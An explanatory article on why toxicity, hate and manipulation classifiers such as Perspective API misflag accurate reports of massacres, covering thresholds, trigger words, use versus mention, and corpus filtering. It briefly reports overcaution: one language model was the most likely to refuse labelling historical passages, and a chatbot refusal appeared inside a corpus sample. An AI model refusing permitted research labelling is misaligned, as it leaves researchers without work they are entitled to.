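# When AI content classifiers mistake accurate reporting of atrocities for manipulation

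## What these classifiers detect and what counts as a mistake

A content classifier is a computer model that gives a text, image or video a score or a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, newspapers use them to sort readers' comments, and AI developers use them to clean the text on which they train language models. Classifiers have trouble with truthful accounts of massacre, genocide and abuse (here called atrocity reports) because abusive and violent posts contain many of the same words and images. People who make these reports want to inform, record, testify or commemorate, and they have to name the killing and the victims and sometimes repeat the killers' slogans. Few researchers have tested classifiers on atrocity reports separately, so much of the evidence comes from related material, such as ordinary news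 or posts that quote hatred to oppose it.

### From labelled examples to an action

To build most classifiers, developers collect a large number of items and have annotators label each one against a written definition. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the annotators' labels. After that, the model can score items that no annotator has labeled.

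The best-documented example is Perspective API, a free comment-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw trained it on 38 million records and that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

A classifier learns its annotators' mistakes. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) reports a comment in Jigsaw's public training data about Zionists and "occultist blood suckers" that 54 crowdworkers had given an average toxicity of only 0.33 out of 1. A classifier also learns accidental patterns in its training data. If most training sentences that name a minority are abusive, the name itself raises the score. An inoffensive word with this effect is called a trigger word. OpenAI's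 developers encountered a version of this problem. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the blank with either a demographic group or an object such as a black blanket, so the hateful and harmless examples differed only in the subject (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026).

Some newer tools don't use a fixed label. Hartmann and colleagues describe Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as taking a written policy as input along with the text, so whoever writes the policy chooses the definition.

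A classifier usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is easy to misread as a measure of severity. OpenAI describes the score from its moderation service as the model's confidence that the item belongs in a category, so a text scored 0.9 need not be worse than one scored 0.5. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* adds that the company calibrates its scores to the likelihood of a match. Perspective's scores lack that calibration, according to Hartmann and colleagues, because Jigsaw normalised them against an artificial dataset in which half the comments were toxic.

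To turn a score into a decision, someone picks a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item or acts on it. Researchers who use Perspective often pick 0.7, and often don't report their choice. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech or graphic violence, and a second system that then deletes the post, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or sends it to a human reviewer. Platforms can set more than one threshold. Kayyali's *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025) describes hate-speech classifiers that send a post to a reviewer at moderate confidence and remove it automatically only at very high confidence. It also describes other classifiers that put a warning screen over graphic material.

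Most removals on Facebook and Instagram happen automatically, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people keeping the most complex and high-impact decisions. Exclusion from a dataset is the least visible action, because the writer of a dropped document gets no notice to appeal against. Hartmann and colleagues note that Google and DeepMind have scored text with Perspective and dropped whatever it flagged before training a language model.

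Some removals involve no judgement of meaning. Matching software compares a new video with stored fingerprints of videos that a platform has already banned. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from a professional association for people who work in moderation, notes the difficulty that a human rights group may post footage to document war crimes and a terrorist organisation may post the same footage as propaganda.

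### Five targets that look alike from outside

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of the conversation. An atrocity report need not be rude to anyone, but it contains words for killing and abuse, and some readers will stop reading.

Hate is a narrower category, and Meta's *Hateful conduct* defines it as "direct attacks against people" based on characteristics such as race, ethnicity or religion. A report on a genocide names the group under attack and may have to repeat the attackers' slurs and animal comparisons.

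An atrocity report meets the definition of OpenAI's "violence" category, rather than just resembling the content it covers, because the category includes any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". A subcategory covers graphic detail. Fiction can also meet the definition. OpenAI's sample is a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8.

*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) defines media bias as the slanting of news through language, framing or selection. A report on a massacre contains emotive words, and it usually presents one side as killers and the other as victims, because that is what happened.

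Manipulation detectors mostly work from lists of persuasion techniques, which are rhetorical devices that annotators mark in a text whether or not its claims are true. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) lists eighteen, including loaded language, which means using emotionally forceful words to influence an audience, and the appeal to fear. An accurate report of a massacre can resemble both, because the word "massacre" is emotionally forceful and the news is frightening.

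### One event, five texts

Suppose militiamen have killed 140 members of a minority, the Senni, in a village called Orlath (both names are invented). Five people write about the killings.

- A news report: "Militiamen shot 140 Senni villagers in Orlath on Tuesday and burned the bodies behind the school, two survivors said."
- A survivor's testimony: "They made my brothers kneel by the well. I lay under the bodies until dark."
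- A perpetrator's words, quoted and condemned: "The commander called the Senni rats. That was an incitement to murder, and he should stand trial for it."
- An endorsement, meaning speech that approves of, calls for or celebrates the harm it names: "Good riddance to the Senni vermin of Orlath. The next village should get the same."
- A denial: "A careful reading of the records suggests that no killings took place at Orlath. The residents had left some weeks earlier."

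These would be roughly the right labels under the definitions above. The bias column assumes that a newspaper printed the text as its own coverage.

| Text | Toxicity | Hate | Graphic violence | Bias | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News report | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Testimony | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Quotation, condemned | no | no | no | no | no |
| Endorsement | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
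| Calm denial | arguable | yes | no | yes | yes |

Some cells are open to argument. A strict annotator could mark "massacre" in a news report as loaded language, and the commander's "rats" is a hard case for any system that cannot separate use (saying something in one's own voice) from mention (citing it to report, discuss or reject it). Meta allows people to repeat hateful speech to condemn or report it, but only where the intention is clear. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* makes a similar exception, but the condemning or educational context must appear in the video itself, not just in the title or description.

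The "yes" for denial under hate also comes from the platforms' rules. YouTube bans "denial or minimization of a well-documented, major violent event", and one of its sample violations concedes that people died "but a truly insignificant number". Meta lists Holocaust denial among the most severe forms of hateful conduct. Whether either company would extend its rule to a village massacre would depend on how large and well documented the event was. The "yes" under manipulation rests on a technique that Da San Martino and colleagues call minimization, making something seem smaller than it is. They picked their eighteen techniques so that annotators could judge them without outside sources. Annotators can't really do that here, because they can't tell that the Orlath denial minimizes anything without knowing what happened at Orlath.

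Truth, tone and stance are three separate properties of a text. Truth is whether its claims match events. Tone is how harsh or emotional its wording is. Stance is the author's attitude to the harm. The news report is true, grim in its wording and does not approve of the killing. The endorsement also correctly assumes that the killings happened, so a fact-checker would find no error in that part, but it differs from the report in stance. The denial is false and mild in tone, and its author's stance is hidden. Tone is the easiest of the three to judge from the wording. Truth often can't be judged from the text at all, yet contestants in the task behind *Hidden Persuasion* (2025) had only the text of each post when they marked manipulation techniques in Telegram posts about the war in Ukraine.

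This is why it is hard to flag the calm denial without also flagging the graphic report. Suppose a hate classifier that responds mainly to tone and vocabulary scores the report 0.8 and the denial 0.1. Any threshold low enough to flag the denial also flags the report, so no threshold gets both right. Fixing this takes a different model, one that scores the denial above the report.

Mihaljević and Steffen ran Perspective on 3,642 German Telegram and Twitter posts from the COVID-19 pandemic, and then on single sentences taken from them. Perspective ranked one pair of sentences in the wrong order. The sentence that affirmed an antisemitic view scored below about 0.2 on every attribute they checked. The other, on a similar topic, criticised antisemitism and contained no abusive language, but it scored above 0.9 for "identity attack" and around 0.7 for "insult". Across the whole set, posts critical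 of antisemitism also scored highest on every attribute except threat. This result is harder to interpret, because most of the critical posts came from Twitter, where scores were generally higher, and some may have insulted the people they criticised. The critical posts are similar to atrocity reports in that many mention the Holocaust, but they do so mainly to object to protesters who compared pandemic rules with Nazi persecution.

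### Counting mistakes

A false positive is an item that a classifier flags although it does not belong to the category. A false negative is an item that belongs to the category but that the classifier misses. Whether a flag is a mistake depends on the category, so a flag on the Orlath news report is a false positive if the label is "hate" but correct if the label is "violence".

Here are invented counts for a hate classifier run on 1,000 posts.

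| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Atrocity reports | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Other harmless posts | 30 | 840 | 870 |

There are 20 false negatives and 45 false positives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. For atrocity reports alone it is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The overall rate is much lower because atrocity reports are only 30 of the 900 harmless items. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) apply the same measure to counterspeech and call the result the "censorship rate". Counterspeech is speech that answers and opposes hateful or false statements, often by repeating them.

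Other measures can make the same classifier look better or worse. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 decisions that were right, is 93.5%. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it caught, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, is 64%, and would be lower if hateful posts were rarer. Kayyali warns that a platform could call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of the three. OpenAI publishes a score that combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and its model gets 0.79 for hate and 0.875 for violence. OpenAI reports these scores by category but not by kind of text, so readers can't tell from them how well the model does on news reports or testimony.

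### Three kinds of fault

When a classifier flags an atrocity report, the fault can lie in the model, the label or how someone uses the label. A practical way to tell is to give a careful reader the text and the label's written definition. If the reader would not apply the label, the model has misapplied it. Perspective made this kind of error when it gave a sentence criticising antisemitism a score of 0.9 for "identity attack". Jigsaw itself published an early example, in which "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Better training data may reduce these errors.

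Sometimes the reader would apply the label too, and the problem is the definition. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that its annotators could apply the label if a comment met either condition. Under that rule, a polite account of a mass grave could count as toxic because readers would turn away from it. A model that reproduced those labels exactly would still be wrong by the published definition, and more training on them would not help.

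Mistakes are harder to identify when classifiers look for bias, because bias has no settled definition. Wessel and colleagues had 354 Americans rate news articles for "linguistic bias" on a scale from 1 to 6, giving different people different definitions. The average was 3.77 for those told to look for biased word choice and 2.97 for those told to look for demeaning labels. The definition affected the ratings of four language models more than it affected people's. The articles were ordinary news, and the definition explained only a small part of the variation in people's ratings (raters who shared a definition also disagreed a good deal). Still, a massacre report could plausibly be judged biased under the "word choice" definition but not under the "demeaning labels" one.

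A definition of toxicity can also cover calmly worded denial. The toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, defines implicit toxicity to include "false claims, or seemingly neutral statements" that serve to marginalise or harm a group, but does not treat direct quotes for analysis as inherently toxic. This definition fits the Orlath texts better than one based on rudeness, but it requires the judge to identify which claims are false.

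The remaining mistake is using a sound label for the wrong purpose. "Depicts death, violence, or physical injury" is a reasonable definition for warning people before they look, but a bad rule for deciding what to delete from a history forum. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. Many users of Perspective applied it well beyond its purpose. Some of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed used a toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that these differ from toxicity.

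Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* sets different actions for different kinds of graphic material. The company removes some footage, puts other images behind a warning screen, and removes remarks that express joy at the suffering shown, but it leaves room for people who want to expose or condemn human rights abuses. Meta can still choose the wrong action. Its *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) describes a video that a news organization posted in 2025 about a Ukrainian combatant who had crawled for five days to escape Russian captivity. The video included an image of a slit throat. Meta removed the video, then decided that this was an error and restored it behind an age-restricted warning screen. Meta still treated the footage as graphic, so the mistake was removing the video instead of restricting it. Meta doesn't say whether a classifier or a human reviewer made that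 choice.

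## A comment-toxicity model applied to television news

By 2020, some political scientists were using Perspective to measure whether American politics had become ruder. It was free and quick, but Jigsaw had trained it on online comments, and nobody had checked whether its scores made sense for news. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) tested this on three programmes: PBS NewsHour, MSNBC's The Rachel Maddow Show and Fox News's Hannity. They used ordinary political news, not atrocity reports, and half of the study tests single words. But many of the words that caused problems are hard to avoid in an account of a massacre.

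### People and Perspective ranked the shows differently

The researchers took transcripts from the 17 days in February 2019 on which all three shows aired, 51 in total. For each transcript, a research assistant marked the speaker turns that seemed notably civil or uncivil. An assistant then cut a passage of about 200 words around each marked turn and added some random passages, for a total of 219 snippets. Two new raters scored every snippet on four ten-point scales (polite to rude, friendly to hostile, cooperative to quarrelsome, calm to agitated) without knowing why it was selected. Each snippet's rating was the average of these scores, from 1 (most civil) to 10 (least civil). The raters agreed well, with correlations of 0.75 or more for five of the six pairs.

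Perspective then scored the same material. For the transcripts, the researchers counted the turns with a toxicity score of at least 0.5, and for the snippets they used the score itself.

| Show | Uncivil turns per show, human count | Toxic turns per show, Perspective | Snippet incivility, human (1–10) | Snippet toxicity, Perspective (0–1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox | 4.53 | 6.18 | 7.09 | 0.33 |
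| MSNBC | 1.24 | 0.29 | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| PBS | 0.29 | 1.41 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

People found Fox the least civil show and PBS the most civil. Perspective also ranked Fox least civil, but it ranked MSNBC the most civil and PBS second. Based on the averages, Perspective flagged about 24 turns on PBS over the whole month, where the human reader had marked 5, and 5 turns on MSNBC, where the reader had marked 21. The correlation between human and machine results was 0.29 across transcripts and 0.51 across snippets, where 1 is perfect agreement.

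Perspective missed sarcasm on MSNBC. One speaker mocked the president for proposing fireworks on the Fourth of July as if the idea were new. People rated the passage 7.63 for incivility, but Perspective gave it 0.10. On PBS, it made the opposite error and gave high scores to civil speech, which is the error that matters for atrocity reports.

The way the tool was used is partly to blame. Toxicity is not the same as incivility, and the cut-off of 0.5 was low. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) reports that Jigsaw recommended 0.7, and a higher threshold would have flagged fewer PBS turns. But Perspective also did poorly in a later test on tweets by members of Congress, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, where its best combined score for precision and recall was 0.33 out of 1.

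### Testing one word at a time

To find out what was raising the scores, Hede and colleagues picked about a thousand words from each show, choosing those that did most to separate the shows' average scores. After removing duplicates they had 2,671. Two of the researchers went through the list without seeing any scores for the words and judged 65 of them offensive. The team then put every word into five short sentences and ran each sentence through Perspective:

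- We wrote WORD on the page.
- They whispered WORD to themselves.
- I erased the word WORD from the page.
- You didn't write WORD.
- Did he say WORD?

All five sentences mention the word instead of using it, so none of them should count as toxic, whatever the word is. An inoffensive word was an "error trigger" if at least one of its five sentences scored 0.5 or more. A "sub-error trigger" scored below 0.5 in all five but had an unusually high average. The cut-off was about 0.11, which is two standard deviations above the average for 742 common words from turns with low toxicity scores (mean 0.09, standard deviation 0.01).

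Of the 50 error triggers on the published list, 23 concern violence or sex, including "kill", "killed", "killing", "murdered", "die", "shooting", "beheaded", "annihilation", "rape" and "raped". Another 17 concern identity, including "Muslim", "Islam", "Jew" and "women". "Rats" is also on the list, so the sentence condemning the Orlath commander for calling the Senni rats contains a trigger. A reporter could avoid "killed" by writing "lost their lives", but that would hide that somebody killed them.

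The 325 sub-error triggers include "death", "war", "violence", "children", "slavery", "infanticide", "Syria" and "Yemen". This list deserves less weight because its threshold was low. The average for all the inoffensive words was itself 0.11, and "eggs", "welcome" and "p.m." also passed the threshold. Neither "massacre" nor "genocide" is on either list, possibly because the sampling missed them.

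The 65 offensive words averaged 0.48, and just over half reached the error level in at least one sentence. This matters for anyone who has to repeat a perpetrator's insults to report them.

### How a word acquires a high score

Hede and colleagues suggest that threats of death and sexual violence are common in toxic comments, and that Perspective therefore learned to associate words with related meanings with toxicity. They could not inspect Perspective's training data, so this is an informed guess for words like "killed". Jigsaw's own researchers had already demonstrated the process for identity words. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained toxicity models on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

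Those percentages understate the problem. In their test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. At that rate, 100,000 comments would include 9,600 toxic ones, of which 288 would contain "gay". The word would appear in 500 comments overall, so about 58% of the comments containing it would be toxic. During training, raising the score of every comment with "gay" in it reduces the model's errors, because more than half of those comments are toxic. Only the harmless comments containing the word counteract this. Dixon and colleagues note that their models could use context, but that the data contained too few examples to force them to. This is why "I am a gay man" received a toxic score. The same would happen to "killed" if most commenters who used it were threatening someone.

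Their remedy was to add 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. This cut the differences in false positive rates between identity terms by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages did not help. All 51 terms they looked at were identity words, however, so the remedy did nothing for words about violence. (Later methods for weakening such associations come up in the section on training.)

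The correction did not fully solve the problem for identity words either. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compared the original Perspective model with a corrected one and found less bias, but still some. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* (2020) reported a toxicity score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% for the same sentence with "French man" instead of "Black woman". "Gay" and "Muslim" were still on the list that Hede and colleagues published in 2021.

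### A toy model

A very simple classifier shows what happens when words carry fixed weights. It starts from a constant, called the bias, adds a weight for each word in the text, and converts the total *t* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Suppose that training has produced a bias of −3.0 and weights of +1.8 for "killed", +1.7 for "raped" and +0.2 for "coming", and that every other word here has a weight of zero. (All of these numbers are invented.)

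| Text | Total | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Soldiers killed eleven villagers and raped two others." | −3.0 + 1.8 + 1.7 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| "Soldiers neither killed nor raped anyone there." | −3.0 + 1.8 + 1.7 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| "Soldiers killed eleven villagers." | −3.0 + 1.8 = −1.2 | 0.23 |
| "Those villagers had it coming." | −3.0 + 0.2 = −2.8 | 0.06 |

The report of the killings and rapes scores ten times as high as the sentence that approves of them. The sentence denying them gets the same score as the report, because "neither" has no weight and the model has no other way to represent negation. One trigger word leaves the score well below 0.5 and two push it over, which is why Hede and colleagues worried about sentences with several triggers that are each too weak to cause an error alone. The weights are invented but not extreme, since a model based only on the Wikipedia counts above would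 give "gay" a weight of about +2.5.

Perspective was more sophisticated than this. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes its original version as a convolutional neural network from 2017. Such a network looks for patterns in short runs of neighbouring words, so it can learn that "killed it" in a comment about a concert is praise. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) describes a later version, for which Jigsaw trained a smaller convolutional network for each language to imitate BERT, a larger model that interprets each word in the context of all the others.

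Nogara and colleagues cite a test in which rearranging a sentence, or turning it from active to passive, significantly changed its Perspective toxicity score even though the meaning stayed the same. Rearranging words does not change the toy model's score.

A model that can use context may still depend mostly on one word. *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, a Scientific American article by the developers of Detoxify, an open-source classifier built with models such as BERT, gives an example. "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7% for toxicity, but only 0.05% without "stupid". To match that jump, the toy model would need to give "stupid" a weight of about +13.4, more than seven times the weight of "killed".

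Jigsaw's newer model had a similar weakness. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a transformer (the same family of models as BERT) that reads text as raw bytes and so needs no fixed vocabulary. They tested it with a measure from Borkan and colleagues, the chance that a harmless sentence naming a group scores lower than a toxic sentence that does not name it. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the result was 0.5 or less, no better than chance. The model went into service in December 2021, but only for ten new languages, while English stayed on the older system.

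### How much the trigger words mattered

Only one of the snippets that people rated civil or borderline scored above 0.5, so the trigger words hardly ever got a whole snippet flagged. Most shorter pieces of speech also seem to have passed. Hede and colleagues counted 196 PBS segments with at least one error trigger, while Perspective flagged about 24 PBS turns. If those segments are speaker turns, as seems likely, Perspective flagged at most one in eight turns that contained a trigger.

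The extra flags did distort the average. PBS had so little incivility that one wrongly flagged turn per show multiplied its count by almost five. That many mistakes would be tolerable for moderating comments but not for ranking broadcasters. Hede and colleagues make the same distinction, calling sub-error triggers acceptable noise for Perspective's original purpose.

The study also does not prove that the trigger words caused the swap between PBS and MSNBC. MSNBC had only 55 segments with an error trigger, which fits the explanation, but the researchers did not replace the triggers and score the transcripts again. The snippet scores may have a technical problem too. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. The snippets averaged 207 words, or over 1,000 characters, so if the limit already applied in this study, Perspective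 scored less than half of a typical snippet. Some of the sarcasm it missed on MSNBC, and some of the trigger words that seemed to have no effect, may have come after the first 501 characters.

The study's closest example to an atrocity report is a PBS passage in which a woman describes being sexually abused and then "lent out to politicians and to academics". It contains the error triggers "sexual" and "intercourse", several sub-error triggers, and the word "disgusting", which the researchers had classed as offensive. They include it in a group of PBS passages that contain offensive words, and they consider most of those passages civil overall, but they don't give its Perspective score. A report on a massacre would usually have more trigger words per sentence than an evening of political news, so Perspective might flag such reports more often, though this study can't show whether it does.

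### Higher scores for German

Perspective also gave German text higher scores than the same text in English. Nogara and colleagues machine-translated a random sample of 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. At Jigsaw's recommended threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English, and averaged over different thresholds, more than four times as many. Scores for Italian tweets barely changed after translation, so the translation software is probably not the cause.

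German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, and Wikipedia is closer in tone to a factual report than vaccine tweets are. Trigger words do not seem to explain the gap, since the researchers looked for words that accounted for the odd scores and found none. But Perspective kept returning the same few exact values for German text, which suggests a fault inside the model. AlgorithmWatch had found a language gap in 2020, when a sentence by someone describing himself as a gay man scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

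Mihaljević and Steffen's posts, discussed in the previous section, were in German, so some of the scores may be inflated. This inflation is less likely to explain why their two sentences were ordered wrongly, because both were in German.

### Who relied on Perspective, and its closure

According to the model card published by Mitchell and colleagues, Perspective was intended to support human moderators, not to fully automate moderation. Its users included the New York Times and Vox Media, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and Reddit and El País, according to Nogara and colleagues. Researchers also applied it to text other than comments. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 83 tested Perspective itself, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter language models' training data.

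Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and will close it at the end of the year. It says there is less demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with moving to another one. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but these don't show how older versions behaved. Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. "Killed" and "raped" may therefore have scored differently in 2026 than they did for Hede and colleagues. Their transcripts and ratings remain public, but from January 2027 nobody will be able to test how Perspective scores the five sentences with "massacre" or "genocide" put into them.

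## Toxicity filters applied to historical texts

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which developers usually filter before training because a model trained on abuse tends to produce abuse. Developers who release a model's weights (the internal numbers, which anyone can then download and alter) have another reason to filter. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) argue that these developers can't put a safety system between the model and its users, and that other people can quickly undo the safety training.

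A filter that drops a record of a massacre removes a source from which the model could have learned that it happened. Thousands of other documents still describe a famous genocide, but a single newspaper report may be the only record of a village's destruction.

### Word lists

The crudest filters look for forbidden words. C4 is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that was used to train models such as T5. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word on a public blocklist, which was first compiled to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions.

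*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), which contained 21% of the text. On average, the removed documents were more than three times as long as those that stayed. Long documents, such as trial records and collections of testimony, are more likely to be removed because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

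In a sample of 100,000 documents removed by a blocklist, Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, law and politics. They did not look for atrocity reports, but the blocklist includes "sex", so it would have removed a page about wartime sex slavery. They recommend against using blocklists at all. Old texts pose another problem because word usage changes over time. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found that "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal.

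A classifier can replace the list, but how much text it removes depends heavily on the threshold. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered C4 with Perspective. Dropping documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the collection, a threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. For comparison, the inoffensive words that Hede and colleagues tested averaged 0.11 in short, harmless sentences.

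### Reading the highest-scoring passages

Arnett and colleagues worked on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from the Paris company PleIAs. By 2025 it held about two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, *Common Corpus*, 2025). It includes government documents, scientific papers, code and web text, as well as the books and periodicals relevant here, most of which date from the 18th and 19th centuries. The software that converted scans of their pages into text made many errors.

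The researchers ran existing toxicity classifiers on a sample and read the passages that scored highest. The only classifier they name was built on RoBERTa and trained on modern web text. Many of the top passages were not toxic by the researchers' own standards. They don't say how many, so their examples show the kinds of error but not how common each kind is.

| Passage | Score | Suggested cause |
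| --- | --- | --- |
| Account of a drunken man who cut his mother's throat | 0.99 | Words of violence |
| Advice to railway officers against spying on their men, followed by census news | not given | "Fear, hate and strike" and "army" |
| Food laws and tithes from the Bible | 0.99 | Archaic language |
| French inscriptions on 18th-century church bells | 0.97 | Capital letters, garbled characters, a foreign language |

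The first passage is the closest to an atrocity report, although it concerns one killing. It reads like a newspaper crime report, though Arnett and colleagues call its style literary and worry about losing literature. It also quotes the killer shouting "I'll kill her". A threat like that would deserve a high score in a comment, so the passage's score may come from the quotation as much as from the description.

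### Violent words, old language and bad scans

Arnett and colleagues inferred these causes from reading the passages, and most of the examples combine several of them. The bell inscriptions are in French, in capitals, and full of garbled characters. The Bible passage has almost no violent vocabulary, so unfamiliar grammar is a plausible explanation, but "stranger" and "alien" might also have raised the score. Rescoring the verses in modern English would help distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers don't report such a test.

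These causes need different remedies. Scanning errors can be corrected, and Arnett and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Borenstein and colleagues in which such errors made toxicity classification less accurate. For archaic language, classifiers need training examples from the same period. Neither remedy would help with a cleanly scanned, modern account of a massacre, which would still contain the trigger words described in the previous section.

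### Two million labels and a small classifier

Arnett and colleagues built their own classifier. They took two million passages from 13 collections in nine languages and scored each from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A passage that mentions stereotypes or violence objectively can still score 0, while a 3 means the passage openly promotes hatred or calls for violence.

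People scored only about 15 passages, all from American newspapers, and used these to choose a language model and refine its instructions. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, while Claude 3 Haiku tended to score too high and was the most likely to refuse. Meta's Llama 3.1 came closest to the human scores, so the researchers used it to label the two million passages, which they published as ToxicCommons.

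They then trained a much smaller model, Celadon, on 640,808 of the labelled passages. It scores 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, where Llama needed 205. Most passages score 0 on most dimensions, so a model could look accurate by always answering 0. To prevent this, the training program adjusted the weight of each score *i* by the formula

w_i = 4 × log(1 + E_i) / Σ_k log(1 + E_k)

where E_i counts the passages that wrongly received score *i* plus those that should have received it and did not. Scores that Celadon often got wrong therefore counted for more.

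This is how Celadon's violence scores compared with Llama's on passages kept out of training:

| Llama's score | Celadon: 0 | Celadon: 1 | Celadon: 2 | Celadon: 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70,466 | 10,865 | 1,881 | 276 |
| 1 | 4,072 | 21,710 | 3,040 | 491 |
| 2 | 774 | 2,612 | 10,144 | 849 |
| 3 | 248 | 616 | 1,042 | 4,212 |

Celadon and Llama gave the same violence score to 79.9% of passages. Averaging the agreement rate across the four possible scores, so that the zeros don't dominate, gives 74.5%, the best result of the five dimensions. Celadon gave a higher score to 13,022 (15.6%) of the 83,488 passages that Llama scored 0. Overall, it scored violence too high 17,402 times and too low 9,364 times, although Arnett and colleagues write that it does not often score too high. The difference is partly because a 0 can only be overestimated.

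All of these figures measure agreement with Llama, so they don't show whether Llama's own labels are right.

### Chronicle or praise

The violence dimension is meant to separate reporting violence from promoting it, but its criteria conflict. A chronicle that records 140 deaths without comment should score 0 because it is objective. It is also uncritical, and Llama's instructions define the category as text that "uncritically describes or promotes" violent behaviour. The definition for human annotators includes "overly graphic descriptions of violence", whether or not the text approves of the violence.

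The examples show the same confusion. One passage, apparently a witness's testimony, ends with the discovery of a child lying in a yard. The human annotators gave it a 1 for violence while noting that it did not promote or incite any, which should have made it a 0 on their own scale. They gave a 0 to a report of a grocery shop brawl in which a man knocked out two others with a hammer, but Llama gave it a 2.

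Llama gave the top score of 3 to a story about police racing to stop white supremacists from attacking Black and Hispanic communities, on the grounds that the text promoted violent themes, though the story is plainly on the side of the police. Arnett and colleagues list the story among examples from public-domain American newspapers, but it mentions social media and online radicalisation, which are out of place in a historical collection. Another example breaks off into a chatbot's refusal to continue. A language model probably wrote these parts, perhaps while correcting scanning errors. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that their correction model sometimes rewrites badly damaged text instead of correcting it.

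Arnett and colleagues say that every model they tested was very sensitive to descriptions of violent events. In Celadon's training data, 36% of passages have a violence score above 0, compared with 2% to 12% on the other dimensions. The researchers did not test pairs of texts in which one reports a killing and the other celebrates it. Judging by the examples, the labels do not reliably distinguish reporting from celebration.

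### Warnings and rewriting

The rules for acting on the scores are more forgiving. A passage stays unchanged if its five scores total 3 or less and none is above 2. If the total is between 4 and 6, or is 3 from a single score, Llama writes a content warning for it. Llama is given a passage to rewrite only if the total is 7 or more, and it can still classify the passage as harmless and return it unchanged.

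A text can score at most 3 for violence, so a report of a massacre that scores in no other category would get a warning at worst. A report of a genocide is at greater risk of being rewritten, because the killers choose their victims by race, origin or religion. If the report quotes the killers' reasons, it could plausibly score 3 for violence, 3 for race and 1 for religion, which is enough for rewriting.

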